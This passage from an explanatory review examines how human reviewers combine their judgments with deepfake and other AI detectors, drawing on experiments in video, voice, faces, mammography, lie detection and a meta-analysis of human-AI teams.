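Mittal and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the detector took over whenever it was more confident than the listener. Listeners would then make 56% of the decisions, and accuracy would be about 84.5%. They present this as evidence that people and machines have complementary strengths. The combination is more accurate than listeners alone, but it falls below the 87.7% they report for the detector and only matches the detector accuracy implied by their counts. Their better argument for keeping a person involved is that a company can't recover a call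 it has cut off, as it could a message in a spam folder.

In the listening game in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021), the earlier study by Müller and colleagues mentioned above, players learned the AI's answer only after giving their own, and they could not then change theirs. The study compared people with the AI but did not measure how well the two do together, so it cannot show whether people add anything to a voice detector.

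### Telling people the false-alarm rate

In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how knowing a detector's error rate affects the way people use it. They recruited 400 Americans, of whom 390 gave usable answers. Each participant judged 32 faces with each of two supposed detectors, one described as wrongly flagging 3% of real images and the other 30%. Half of the participants first read about two harmful uses of synthetic images, a fake kidnapping and cyberbullying.

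The researchers wrote the verdicts themselves instead of using a real detector, and made half of them wrong for each supposed system, regardless of the rate they had stated. The table shows how often people followed each kind of verdict.

| Group | Stated false-alarm rate | Followed "synthetic" | Followed "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not read about harms | 3% | 59% | 67% |
| Did not read about harms | 30% | 53% | 74% |
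| Read about harms | 3% | 57% | 70% |
| Read about harms | 30% | 63% | 72% |

Among people who had not read about harms, the higher false-alarm rate made "synthetic" verdicts less persuasive and "real" verdicts more persuasive. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people assumed a detector that flags too much must rarely miss a fake. That assumption is sensible if the two detectors differ only in how readily they flag an image. But participants did not know how many fakes either detector missed, and if both missed the same number, a "real" verdict from the one with more false alarms would be slightly less reliable.

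A simpler reading of the figures is that the verdicts influenced people about equally whichever false-alarm rate was stated, but the 30% rate shifted their response bias, making them more willing to answer "real" whatever the verdict was. In this group, people who thought the rate was 3% answered "synthetic" on 59% of the images with a "synthetic" verdict and 33% of those with a "real" verdict, a difference of 26 points. With the 30% rate, the difference was 27 points.

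People who had read about harms reacted differently, following "synthetic" verdicts more often when the stated false-alarm rate was higher. The small difference for "real" verdicts could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who see a high risk prefer a detector that flags too much to one that misses fakes. However, at the end of the experiment, those who had read about harms did not rate the risk of synthetic images higher than the others did. Reading about harms seems to have changed their behaviour, but the experiment cannot show that a greater sense of risk was the reason.

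Trust did not explain the results either. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their trust in the supposedly better detector at 3.75 and in the worse one at 3.62, and their trust did not predict whether they followed a verdict. They rated their trust in other people at 5.34.

The experiment measures how much people depend on a detector, not how accurate they could be with a useful one. Half the verdicts were wrong, so following them could not help anyone. There was also no group without advice, which makes it hard to interpret the finding that people followed "real" verdicts more often than "synthetic" ones. The Florida students called about two-thirds of computer-generated and real faces "real" with no advice, so people with the same leaning would appear to follow most "real" verdicts even if they ignored them. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* has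 a similar limit. Its participants judged 80 faces with guidance labelled as coming from a person or an AI, and half of that guidance was also wrong.

### Warnings and marks from other viewers

Some systems warn viewers without giving a verdict on a particular item. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told people who were about to watch five videos that at least one was a deepfake. Only one was. The warning made viewers suspicious but didn't identify the fake. Only 21.6% flagged the deepfake alone, and nearly half flagged more than one video.

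Collab, a browser plug-in (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lets people draw a box around a suspicious part of a video, name the fault and state their confidence. The plug-in merges overlapping boxes and shows them to later viewers, who can hover over a box to see the likely fault and the combined confidence of the people who marked it.

Ninety people used an imitation social media site for seven days. It held 240 videos, half of them fake, from four public collections. A third of the participants used Collab, a third saw other people's marks unmerged, and a third saw no marks but their own. The researchers counted a video as flagged if a participant marked it with at least 80% confidence. They scored the groups by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged videos that are fake) with the detection rate:

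F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Collab users scored 0.883, those who saw unmerged marks 0.849 and those who saw none 0.795. Only the difference between the highest and lowest scores was statistically significant, so sharing marks seems to help, but it is unclear whether merging them does. Collab users also drew smaller boxes and named more specific faults, such as "blurry" instead of "mismatch". They were more accurate than people who saw no marks, but less confident on average (87% against 93%).

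The scores need careful interpretation. People who saw no marks annotated about 62 videos each, yet the group's reported detection rate is 82%, which would be 98 of the 120 fakes. No one could find 98 fakes with 62 annotations, so the scores must either pool several people's marks or leave out videos that a person never reached, and they may not describe a single reviewer. Zhang and colleagues also chose the 80% threshold partly because it gave the best F1 on the same data.

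Zhang and colleagues did not run a detector on these 240 videos. They compare Collab with published results for detectors on the same collections, but those results come from different selections of videos and sometimes use different measures. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the viewers would have outperformed a detector or improved on its verdicts. The system also cannot help the first people who see a new video.

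### The three baselines side by side

| Study and material | People alone | Detector alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues, videos | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Mittal and colleagues, voices | 73% | 88% | 79% |
| Boyd and colleagues, faces, conventional detector | 56% | 50% | 59% |
| Boyd and colleagues, faces, human-guided detector | 56% | 60% | 61% |
| Boyd and colleagues, faces, invented verdicts | 56% | 90% | 63% (65% if told the AI's accuracy) |
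| Boyd and colleagues, faces, invented verdicts | 56% | 10% | 57% |
| Zhou and colleagues, faces, invented verdicts | Not measured | 50% by design | Measured only as agreement |
| Zhang and colleagues, videos (F1) | 0.795 | Not measured | 0.883, with other viewers' marks |

Wherever the detector was much better than people, its advice closed only part of the gap. It closed about half in the video experiment, slightly less than half with voices, and about a fifth with faces and with the AI that was right 90% of the time when people weren't told its accuracy. People with advice did better than both people alone and the detector alone only with the three least accurate sets of verdicts that Boyd and colleagues tried, which were right 10%, 50% and 60% of the time. The margin was 1 to 3 points, which fits the override condition.

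How much of the gap people close may depend on the workflow as well as the material. In the video and voice experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing the detector's. In the face experiments, they saw the verdict with the image, as they would in most reviews where a person has the final say. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to the two workflows, so comparing their results cannot show which works better.

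### Trained reviewers and current generators

Almost none of these participants had training in forensics, and they judged short runs of items without feedback. Longer sessions could change their behaviour. Over 20 clips, Groh and colleagues' recruited participants became steadily more likely to answer "deepfake", and by the end they caught about 18% more fakes but did about 18% worse on genuine clips. Fakes were also far more common in these experiments than in most real review queues. In the experiment on matching photographs, people developed a response bias when mismatches were rare.

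Experiments with invented verdicts may also understate how selectively a reviewer could learn to follow a detector after months of using it. A real detector tends to fail on particular kinds of material, such as clips with two people in them, and an experienced reviewer might learn to expect this. When researchers make verdicts wrong to fill a quota, the errors have no such pattern. Invented verdicts are still good for measuring how far people follow advice.

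The fakes are also old. Boyd and colleagues' newest generator dates from 2021, and the deepfake videos date from 2019 or 2020. Newer images are not always harder for people. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people were right on about 85% of both real and AI-generated portraits. They caught 80% of the portraits made with ChatGPT-4o and 89% of those made with Google's Imagen 3. To match a detector that is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who is right 85% of the time would need to resist its wrong verdicts about 3.4 times as often as its right ones, while a reviewer who is right 66% of the time would need to do so 9.8 times as often. But general-purpose AI models now outperform young adults on these portraits, so the accuracy a reviewer has to match has also risen.

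Training could further improve reviewers' accuracy. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, taught 524 people to look for visible faults in faces made by five generators. Training improved accuracy for most of the generators, and lessons about a specific generator usually helped more than general lessons. The 342 people who returned five months later showed no significant decline.

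The faults differ greatly between generators, though. Overly smooth skin appeared in more than half of the faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 but in no more than a fifth of those from GPT-5. Neither set had the odd teeth common in faces from some older generators. A reviewer trained on one generator may therefore need retraining for the next, just as a detector needs new training data.

It is unclear how trained people would treat a detector's advice. Guo, Jia and colleagues found that their participants' confidence and accuracy both stayed higher. Confident reviewers might keep more of their right answers when the detector is wrong, or more of their wrong answers when it is right. The training experiment did not include a detector, and in November 2026 Hashmi and colleagues still listed human-AI collaboration on deepfakes as something researchers need to evaluate.

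## Why reviewers accept wrong verdicts and reject right ones

In the phone-call experiment, the same listeners accepted some of the detector's wrong verdicts and rejected many of its right ones. Experiments on synthetic media measure both failures but reveal little about their causes. Psychologists have mostly studied those causes in other tasks, some of them very different from judging a video.

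### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

Research on overreliance grew out of aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, details an experiment of the same design. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

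Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.2 for students without it. When the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges or the map, students followed them an average of 3.9 times out of six, and almost a quarter followed them every time. Psychologists call overlooking an event an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error. A reviewer using a deepfake detector makes an omission error by letting through a fake the detector missed, and a commission error by judging a genuine video fake because the detector flagged it.

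Over all 100 events, students with the aid were right on an average of 88.7, and students without it on 83.7. The aid itself was right on 88, so its users did almost exactly as well as it would have done alone. They missed much of their chance to correct its errors, but they didn't lower overall accuracy. Aviation Today (2000) nevertheless treated the results as a warning about cockpit design.

Skitka then tested several safeguards on 144 more students. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error. Neither did telling people in training that they must check each instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Training that explained automation bias cut commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but had no effect on omission errors.

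This task is very different from judging synthetic media, because people could check whether the aid was right by glancing at a gauge. A reviewer can examine a good deepfake carefully and still see nothing wrong.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces automation bias from aviation to medicine and identifies one mammography experiment as the clearest estimate of the bias's size. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

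| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the rating right when the suggestion was wrong.

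It is unclear how much of the drop the wrong suggestions caused. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not measured how the radiologists performed without AI, so some of those 12 mammograms may simply have been hard. BI-RADS also has several categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose a wrong rating.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a real AI system. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

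The readers did not simply copy the AI, however. On 14 cases the AI had wrongly flagged, they were right more often with it than without it (39% against 21%). A change in response bias would fit both results, since readers who had become less willing to call anything cancer would miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Practice may also have contributed, because the reading with AI always came second.

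Judging synthetic media is more like reading mammograms than working in a cockpit. Both tasks involve looking for faint signs in an image, with no certain way to check the answer at the time. But radiologists have years of training in what to look for, while most people who have judged deepfakes in experiments have none.

### Effort, attitudes and knowledge

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what leads people to correct an AI. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the workers had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. They randomly varied whether people who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of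 participants would earn a bonus.

The bonus made no meaningful difference. Having to type in the right figure made people reject fewer wrong figures and fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared in a model that adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. An organisation that makes reviewers write a justification for every override might see the same pattern, which would help if its detector is usually right.

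Under half of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Among these, the more sceptical caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, and Beck and colleagues warn that reviewers who favour AI may rely on it too much. But the advantage of scepticism depends on how often the AI is wrong. The AI was right on only three of the seven figures that counted towards people's scores (43%), and sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures. A detector that is right 95% of the time gives 19 right verdicts for every wrong one, so the same scepticism would probably do more harm than good.

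Participants' knowledge also affected their verdicts. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that also required understanding a rule. People who don't understand an item can accept wrong verdicts and reject right ones even if they have no particular attitude to the machine. Participants spent almost the same time on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so they don't seem to have sensed which ones needed a closer look.

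A reviewer checking a number against a table has the evidence on the screen, which makes the task easier than judging a deepfake. Judging a deepfake is more like catching the errors that depended on accounting rules, because a reviewer who doesn't know what flaws to expect in current fakes can look straight at one and not recognize it.

### Resistance to accusations

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* found strong resistance to right verdicts. In the experiment, 373 participants each read ten written accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation, half of them deceptive. With each account they saw a verdict they believed came from a lie-detecting AI, shown as a position on a slider from certain lie to certain truth. They gave their own answers on another slider. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others, and the researchers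 told each group its rate.

People guided by the better AI reached an AUC of 0.76, well below the AI's 0.90. People guided by the weaker one reached 0.57, compared with the AI's 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper's discussion calls these figures accuracy, but they measure how well the ratings separated true accounts from false ones. If people had kept every verdict of the better AI and changed only its strength, their AUC could not have fallen below about 0.78, so they must have reversed some of its verdicts, most of which were right.

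Participants discounted most of the AI's evidence of lying but accepted most of its support for honest accounts. On a scale from 0 (certain lie) to 100 (certain truth), the AI's "lie" verdicts averaged about 25, while participants' own ratings after those verdicts averaged roughly 45. The AI's "truthful" verdicts averaged about 75, and participants' ratings after them averaged roughly 69.

The more confident the AI's accusation was, the further people's ratings were from it. The paper treats this as aversion to confident accusations, but part of the effect comes from the scale. An accusation at 5 leaves more room for disagreement than one at 45, so even people who ignored the AI would have ended up furthest from its most confident accusations. The same would be true of its "truthful" verdicts, but the gap for those hardly changed with confidence. People therefore did respond to the AI's confidence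 when it judged someone truthful.

The paper gives two reasons for the resistance. First, according to truth-default theory, people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious. An unexplained verdict may not overcome that assumption, particularly when a false accusation has social consequences. Second, people overestimate their own ability to spot lies.

The paper describes an even larger loss in an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021), in which an algorithm detected lies with 69% accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it. Von Schenk and colleagues (2024) found that people who chose to see an algorithm's prediction were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw it automatically, but those who chose to see it may already have been more willing to accuse.

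Lie detection is the closest of these tasks to detecting synthetic media. In both, unaided people do little better than chance, lean towards believing and have no reliable way to check. Calling a video synthetic can also amount to accusing the person who posted it. If reviewers resist "synthetic" verdicts as participants resisted "lie" verdicts, their overrides will mostly let through fakes that the detector caught.

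### Overconfidence and the decision to defer

After the lie-detection task, participants compared their own performance with the AI's on a scale from 1 (the AI was better) to 10 (they were better). Those who had worked with the 89% accurate AI gave an average rating of 5.95, slightly in their own favour. People who rated themselves higher also moved further from the AI's verdicts, with a correlation of 0.34. But they gave these ratings after the task, so some may have concluded that they were better because they had disagreed with the AI so often.

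Overconfidence leads to bad overrides because a reviewer who disagrees with a detector must judge which of them is more likely to be wrong. The reviewer in the earlier examples, who is 66% accurate, is right in only 33% of disagreements with the 80% accurate detector. But people with about 66% accuracy in one deepfake experiment thought they were right about 78% of the time. A reviewer with that belief would estimate a 47% chance of being right in a disagreement, so overruling the detector would seem almost as good as deferring to it. If the reviewer also thought the detector was only 70% accurate, the estimate would rise to 60%, and overruling it every time would seem sensible.

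Learning their true average accuracy could lead such a reviewer to defer more often. But it would not help them choose which verdicts to overrule if they felt equally sure of their right and wrong answers.

### Distrust after seeing errors

Reviewers may also reject right verdicts because they have seen the detector fail. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), cited by Beck and colleagues, found that people turn against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperform people. Some of this caution is reasonable. A detector that has just labeled an obvious fake as real may be worse than its maker claims, and a reviewer who has learned which clips it gets wrong has good reason to overrule it on those clips.

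Two of the experiments give this explanation little support. In the emissions task, three wrong figures at the start did not change how people treated the other seven. In the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants never learned whether the advice was right, yet those who saw only the overall advice rejected about a third of the correct recommendations.

Neither result rules out distrust, because people form impressions of an AI even without feedback. Reviewers who are right 66% of the time and treat their own answers as the truth will think an 80% accurate detector is right only about 60% of the time, and that a perfect detector is wrong a third of the time. Overconfidence can therefore make reviewers distrust a detector that has made few mistakes. An experiment could separate the two causes by telling some reviewers the true answer after each item and withholding it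 from others.

Distrust doesn't necessarily make people check more carefully, either. The students in the flight simulation thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They still missed many of the events it failed to announce.

### Confidence scores and stated accuracy

Dratsch's suggestions for reducing automation bias include showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Skitka's results fit the last suggestion, because students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66).

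In the lie-detection experiment, people saw the AI's confidence in every verdict and still did worse than the AI. But the researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, so a high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would make good use of a score that was lower when the AI was more likely to be wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite several experiments in which such information did help people tell good advice from bad.

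Telling people the AI's overall accuracy had a modest effect. On average, participants' ratings differed from the AI's accusations by 17 points when the AI was 89% accurate and by 22 points when it was 54% accurate. They gave the more accurate AI more weight, but much less than its accuracy warranted. In the earlier experiment with faces, people who learned that the AI was 90% accurate also gained little.

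### Explanations

Mishra and colleagues gave half of their 240 participants written explanations with the advice on car prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generated both the advice and the explanations. People with explanations followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those without. Those with explanations rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points because most of the advice was right, but they did not help people recognise wrong advice.

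Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. When the two agreed, people who saw them rejected wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw only the overall advice. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made no difference. Agreement did not make the advice more reliable, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed. A reviewer who sees a detector's face and voice scores agree could likewise take this as proof that the verdict is right, even if both scores have the same weakness.

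With both explanations and separate assessments, participants' accuracy reached 66.9%, still 8 points below the AI's. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) rose only from about 0.3 to about 0.4.

Showing reviewers which areas of an image had influenced the AI had a much more useful effect in a mammography study. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and finally with AI and heat maps of those areas. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own, they followed the altered ratings in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them.

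Heat maps may have helped because radiologists can judge whether a highlighted area contains anything suspicious. Mishra and colleagues cite Fok and Weld (2024), who argue that explanations are useful mainly when they help people verify an answer. This would also explain why heat maps did not help untrained people judge synthetic faces, since they may not have known what to look for.

The design allows other explanations, though, because the heat maps always came in the last round, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice and used the AI once. They may have learned to be more careful with it. Their accuracy on the unaltered cases was 90.1% in that round, up from 86.2% unaided, so they had not simply started ignoring the AI.

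### Judging before seeing the verdict

Pesapane's team also tested whether judging first, before seeing the AI's rating, helps. Without heat maps, radiologists who judged first changed a correct rating to match the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases. Those who saw the AI's rating from the start followed wrong ratings only slightly more often, at 36.1%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because radiologists whose first rating was wrong had no correct rating to change.

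Mishra and colleagues cite experiments in which "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept advice, reduced overreliance but took more effort. Requiring a first judgment only helps stop people accepting wrong verdicts, however, and it could make them reject more right ones if they become attached to their first answer. In both the video and the voice experiments, people recorded a first judgment and still rejected so many right verdicts that they scored below the detector.

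### What each failure costs

We can separate the effects of accepting wrong verdicts and rejecting right ones when a study reports how people responded to both right and wrong advice. The table shows losses and gains in percentage points. Its mammography figures assume that the published rates apply to the 40 mammograms that included wrong suggestions.

| Task and reviewers | AI alone | Lost by departing from right advice | Gained by correcting wrong advice | Final accuracy |
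|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, flight events, students | 88% | 5.0 | 5.6 | 88.7% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 70% | 14.2 | 5.9 | 61.7% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 70% | 12.4 | 13.7 | 71.3% |
| Mishra and colleagues, car prices, overall advice only | 75% | 24.2 | 10.9 | 61.8% |
| Mishra and colleagues, car prices, explanations and separate assessments | 75% | 17.0 | 8.9 | 66.9% |

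The inexperienced radiologists scored about 8 points lower than the suggestions they were checking. The study is best known for showing overreliance, but they could only have scored lower than the suggestions by rejecting some that were right. The very experienced radiologists rejected right suggestions almost as often, but made up for it by correcting more of the wrong ones.

However, overreliance can make people perform worse than they would without the machine. When the NHS readers used the AI, the number of cancers they caught among those it had missed fell by almost half. They still added something, because the AI alone would have caught none of those cancers.

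Reducing one failure can make the other worse. The car-price participants who saw explanations and separate assessments followed more of the right advice and came closer to the AI's accuracy. But they rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8% among people who saw just the overall advice. This trade-off makes sense if the aim is average accuracy and the detector is better than its reviewers, but not if the reviewer is there to catch a rare mistake that would do great harm.

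## What the meta-analysis of 106 human-AI experiments found

Giving human reviewers the final say has often lowered accuracy when the detector was better than they were, but few experiments on synthetic media have measured this. Vaccaro and colleagues collected a much larger set of experiments on people working with AI, on tasks ranging from classifying images to writing code. They searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments.

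To qualify, a paper had to describe an original experiment and give numerical scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It also had to report how much scores varied between participants, or give enough information to work this out. Many experiments tested several conditions or used several measures, so the 106 experiments produced 370 comparisons.

### What Hedges' g measures

Some experiments measure accuracy, others errors or quality. Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on a common scale with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores:

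g = (average for the combination − average for the baseline) / standard deviation

A correction shrinks the result slightly in small samples. A negative g means the combination did worse than the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

If people with a detector score 5 percentage points below the detector alone, g is −0.5 when the standard deviation is 10 points and −0.25 when it is 20. An average g therefore can't be converted into percentage points of accuracy.

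### Gains over people, losses to the better of the two

| The combination compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better of human or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |

On average, the experiments showed augmentation but not synergy. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 puts the average person with AI above about 74% of people without it. That gain may be overstated, because small experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this pattern when they compared human-AI combinations with the better of the human or AI alone.

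On average, the combinations did somewhat better than AI alone, though the difference could be due to chance. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* describes them as doing no better. A combination can match or beat both the human and the AI on average and still do worse than the better of the two, because which one is better changes from experiment to experiment. The AI was better in 249 comparisons and the human in 121. The −0.23 is therefore the average loss in performance from using both when you already know which is better. Someone who doesn't know could pick the weaker one and do worse than the combination.

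The results differed greatly between kinds of experiment:

| Comparisons | Number | Average g against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 |
| Tasks with two possible answers | 132 | −0.53 |
| Tasks with several categories | 180 | 0.11 |
| Tasks using video | 8 | −0.03 |

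Creation tasks involve open-ended work, such as writing. Their average gain could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Detecting synthetic media is a decision task, usually with two possible answers. Such tasks had an average loss about as large as in the comparisons where the AI was better. The result for video is weak evidence about deepfakes because it comes from only eight comparisons.

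Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference. The average g was between −0.21 and −0.25 with or without explanations.

In three experiments, the human and the AI handled separate parts of the work. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), a model classified the images on which it was predicted to be more confident than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Across the three experiments, the average g was 0.22, but this could easily be due to chance because there were only four comparisons.

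### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative ability with the hotel-review and bird experiment described earlier. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, also included a third task, classifying satellite images:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
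| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Classifying satellite images | About 90% | 73% | No significant change |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it, but the experiment did not test this. The override condition predicts losses to a stronger AI even if people judge advice equally well in every task. The tasks also differed in other ways. A hotel review was either truthful or deceptive, while the bird task had ten species and participants saw sample pictures beforehand, so a wrong bird label may have been easier to notice. With the satellite images, people were far better than the AI but did not do significantly better with its help, perhaps because they had little room to improve.

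The 69% and 90% also seem to come from people who saw more than the AI's answer. For each task, Cabrera and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of three groups. The first group worked alone, the second saw the AI's answers, and the third saw both the answers and warnings about types of item on which the AI did badly. The published confidence intervals for the third group's advantage over people working alone are centred on 14 points for reviews and 8 for birds, which fits the 69% and 90%. The AI's answers without warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task.

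The AI's answers were invented, and participants were told it was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 items of one difficult type and 1 of 5 of another. In the hotel task, the warnings listed the AI's accuracy as 40% on short reviews and 20% on reviews with many exclamation marks. Someone who reversed the AI's verdict on those ten reviews and accepted it on the rest would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, without reading any of the reviews. Participants averaged 69%, so they did not use the AI well even with precise information about when it failed.

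The hotel task also involved no AI-generated text. The truthful reviews came from sites such as TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the deceptive ones. The task tests whether readers can recognise lies written by people, so neither the 55% nor the 73% measures how well people or detectors recognise machine-written text.

### Variation between experiments

The average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular system. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in results reflects real differences between comparisons, not sampling error. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1. If they follow a bell curve, 95% lie between roughly −2.4 and +1.9, and about 42% are above zero. Similarly, in the raw results, the combination beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, though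 some of those gains will be due to chance.

Knowing whether the human or the AI is better explains little of this variation. Among the comparisons where the AI was better, real differences still account for about 98% of the variation in results.

The average also rose, from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this may reflect progress, though the mix of tasks and AI systems may also have changed.

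Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, were the participants in 164 of the 370 comparisons. Participants in the rest included students and doctors. Results did not differ significantly between crowdworkers and experts, but that does not show how a trained forensic reviewer would do with a deepfake detector. People had the final say in over 95% of the systems, so the results also can't show whether other ways of combining people and AI would work better.

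### Whether the baseline is unfair to the combination

Comparing the human-AI combination with whichever of the two scored higher alone could make the combination look worse than it is. Suppose the human and the AI are equally good, and each score is an average over 25 participants. One will score higher by chance, and the comparison uses that score as the baseline. This raises the baseline by about 0.11 standard deviations on average, so a combination exactly as good as either alone would get a g of about −0.11.

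The bias shrinks quickly when either the people or the AI are clearly better, because chance then seldom changes which of them scores higher. With 25 participants and a true gap of half a standard deviation, the bias is less than 0.01. The gaps in these experiments were usually much larger. Where the AI was better, combinations averaged 0.74 above people and about 0.54 below the AI, which suggests a typical gap of well over one standard deviation. The bias may therefore explain some of the −0.23, but very little of the −0.54. It also can't have produced the gain where people were better, because it makes the combination look worse there too.

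A different problem is that some studies measured accuracy on as few as 15 items. With 15 items, the standard error for an AI that is right 75% of the time would be about 11 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 500 items. The meta-analysis weighted results by how much participants varied and did not account for this error. Part of the error cancels out if the AI and the human-AI combination judge the same items, but a study could still misidentify the stronger party.

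### Referees, critics and a successor

In the referee reports published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one referee raised a more basic objection, arguing that either the human or the AI usually dominates average performance, so combining them is unlikely to raise it. In the referee's view, people supervise AI in high-stakes work to prevent rare but serious errors, which an average doesn't capture. Vaccaro and colleagues replied with five papers that had found synergy and added a discussion of rare errors. They did not measure such errors across the experiments, so their results don't show whether a less accurate combination might still prevent the worst mistakes.

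Another referee asked them to analyse the comparisons where the human was better separately from those where the AI was better. The loss where the AI was better stayed almost the same, at −0.53, but the gain where the human was better fell from 0.46 to 0.39.

In a later critique, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 papers, focusing on participants' opportunity to learn. Only 10 papers had told participants the right answers as they worked. The median task had 30 items, and they classified every comparison as coming from a laboratory or online setting.

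Explanations seemed to help only when people also received feedback. The average g was 0.30 with both, though the uncertainty range includes zero, and −0.31 with explanations but no feedback. This could account for the lack of any overall benefit from explanations, but the figure for explanations with feedback comes from only four papers. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so something else about those papers could explain the difference.

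The hotel experiment offers some support for the argument about learning. Among participants who saw the warnings, accuracy averaged 69% and rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points per review. If the rise were steady, accuracy would start at about 60% and end at about 78%, above the AI's 73%. The group of about 25 people is too small to be sure of this, but the result suggests that a short experiment can underestimate how accurate reviewers would become with practice. Working reviewers may learn more slowly, because they seldom find out whether a suspicious video was really fake.

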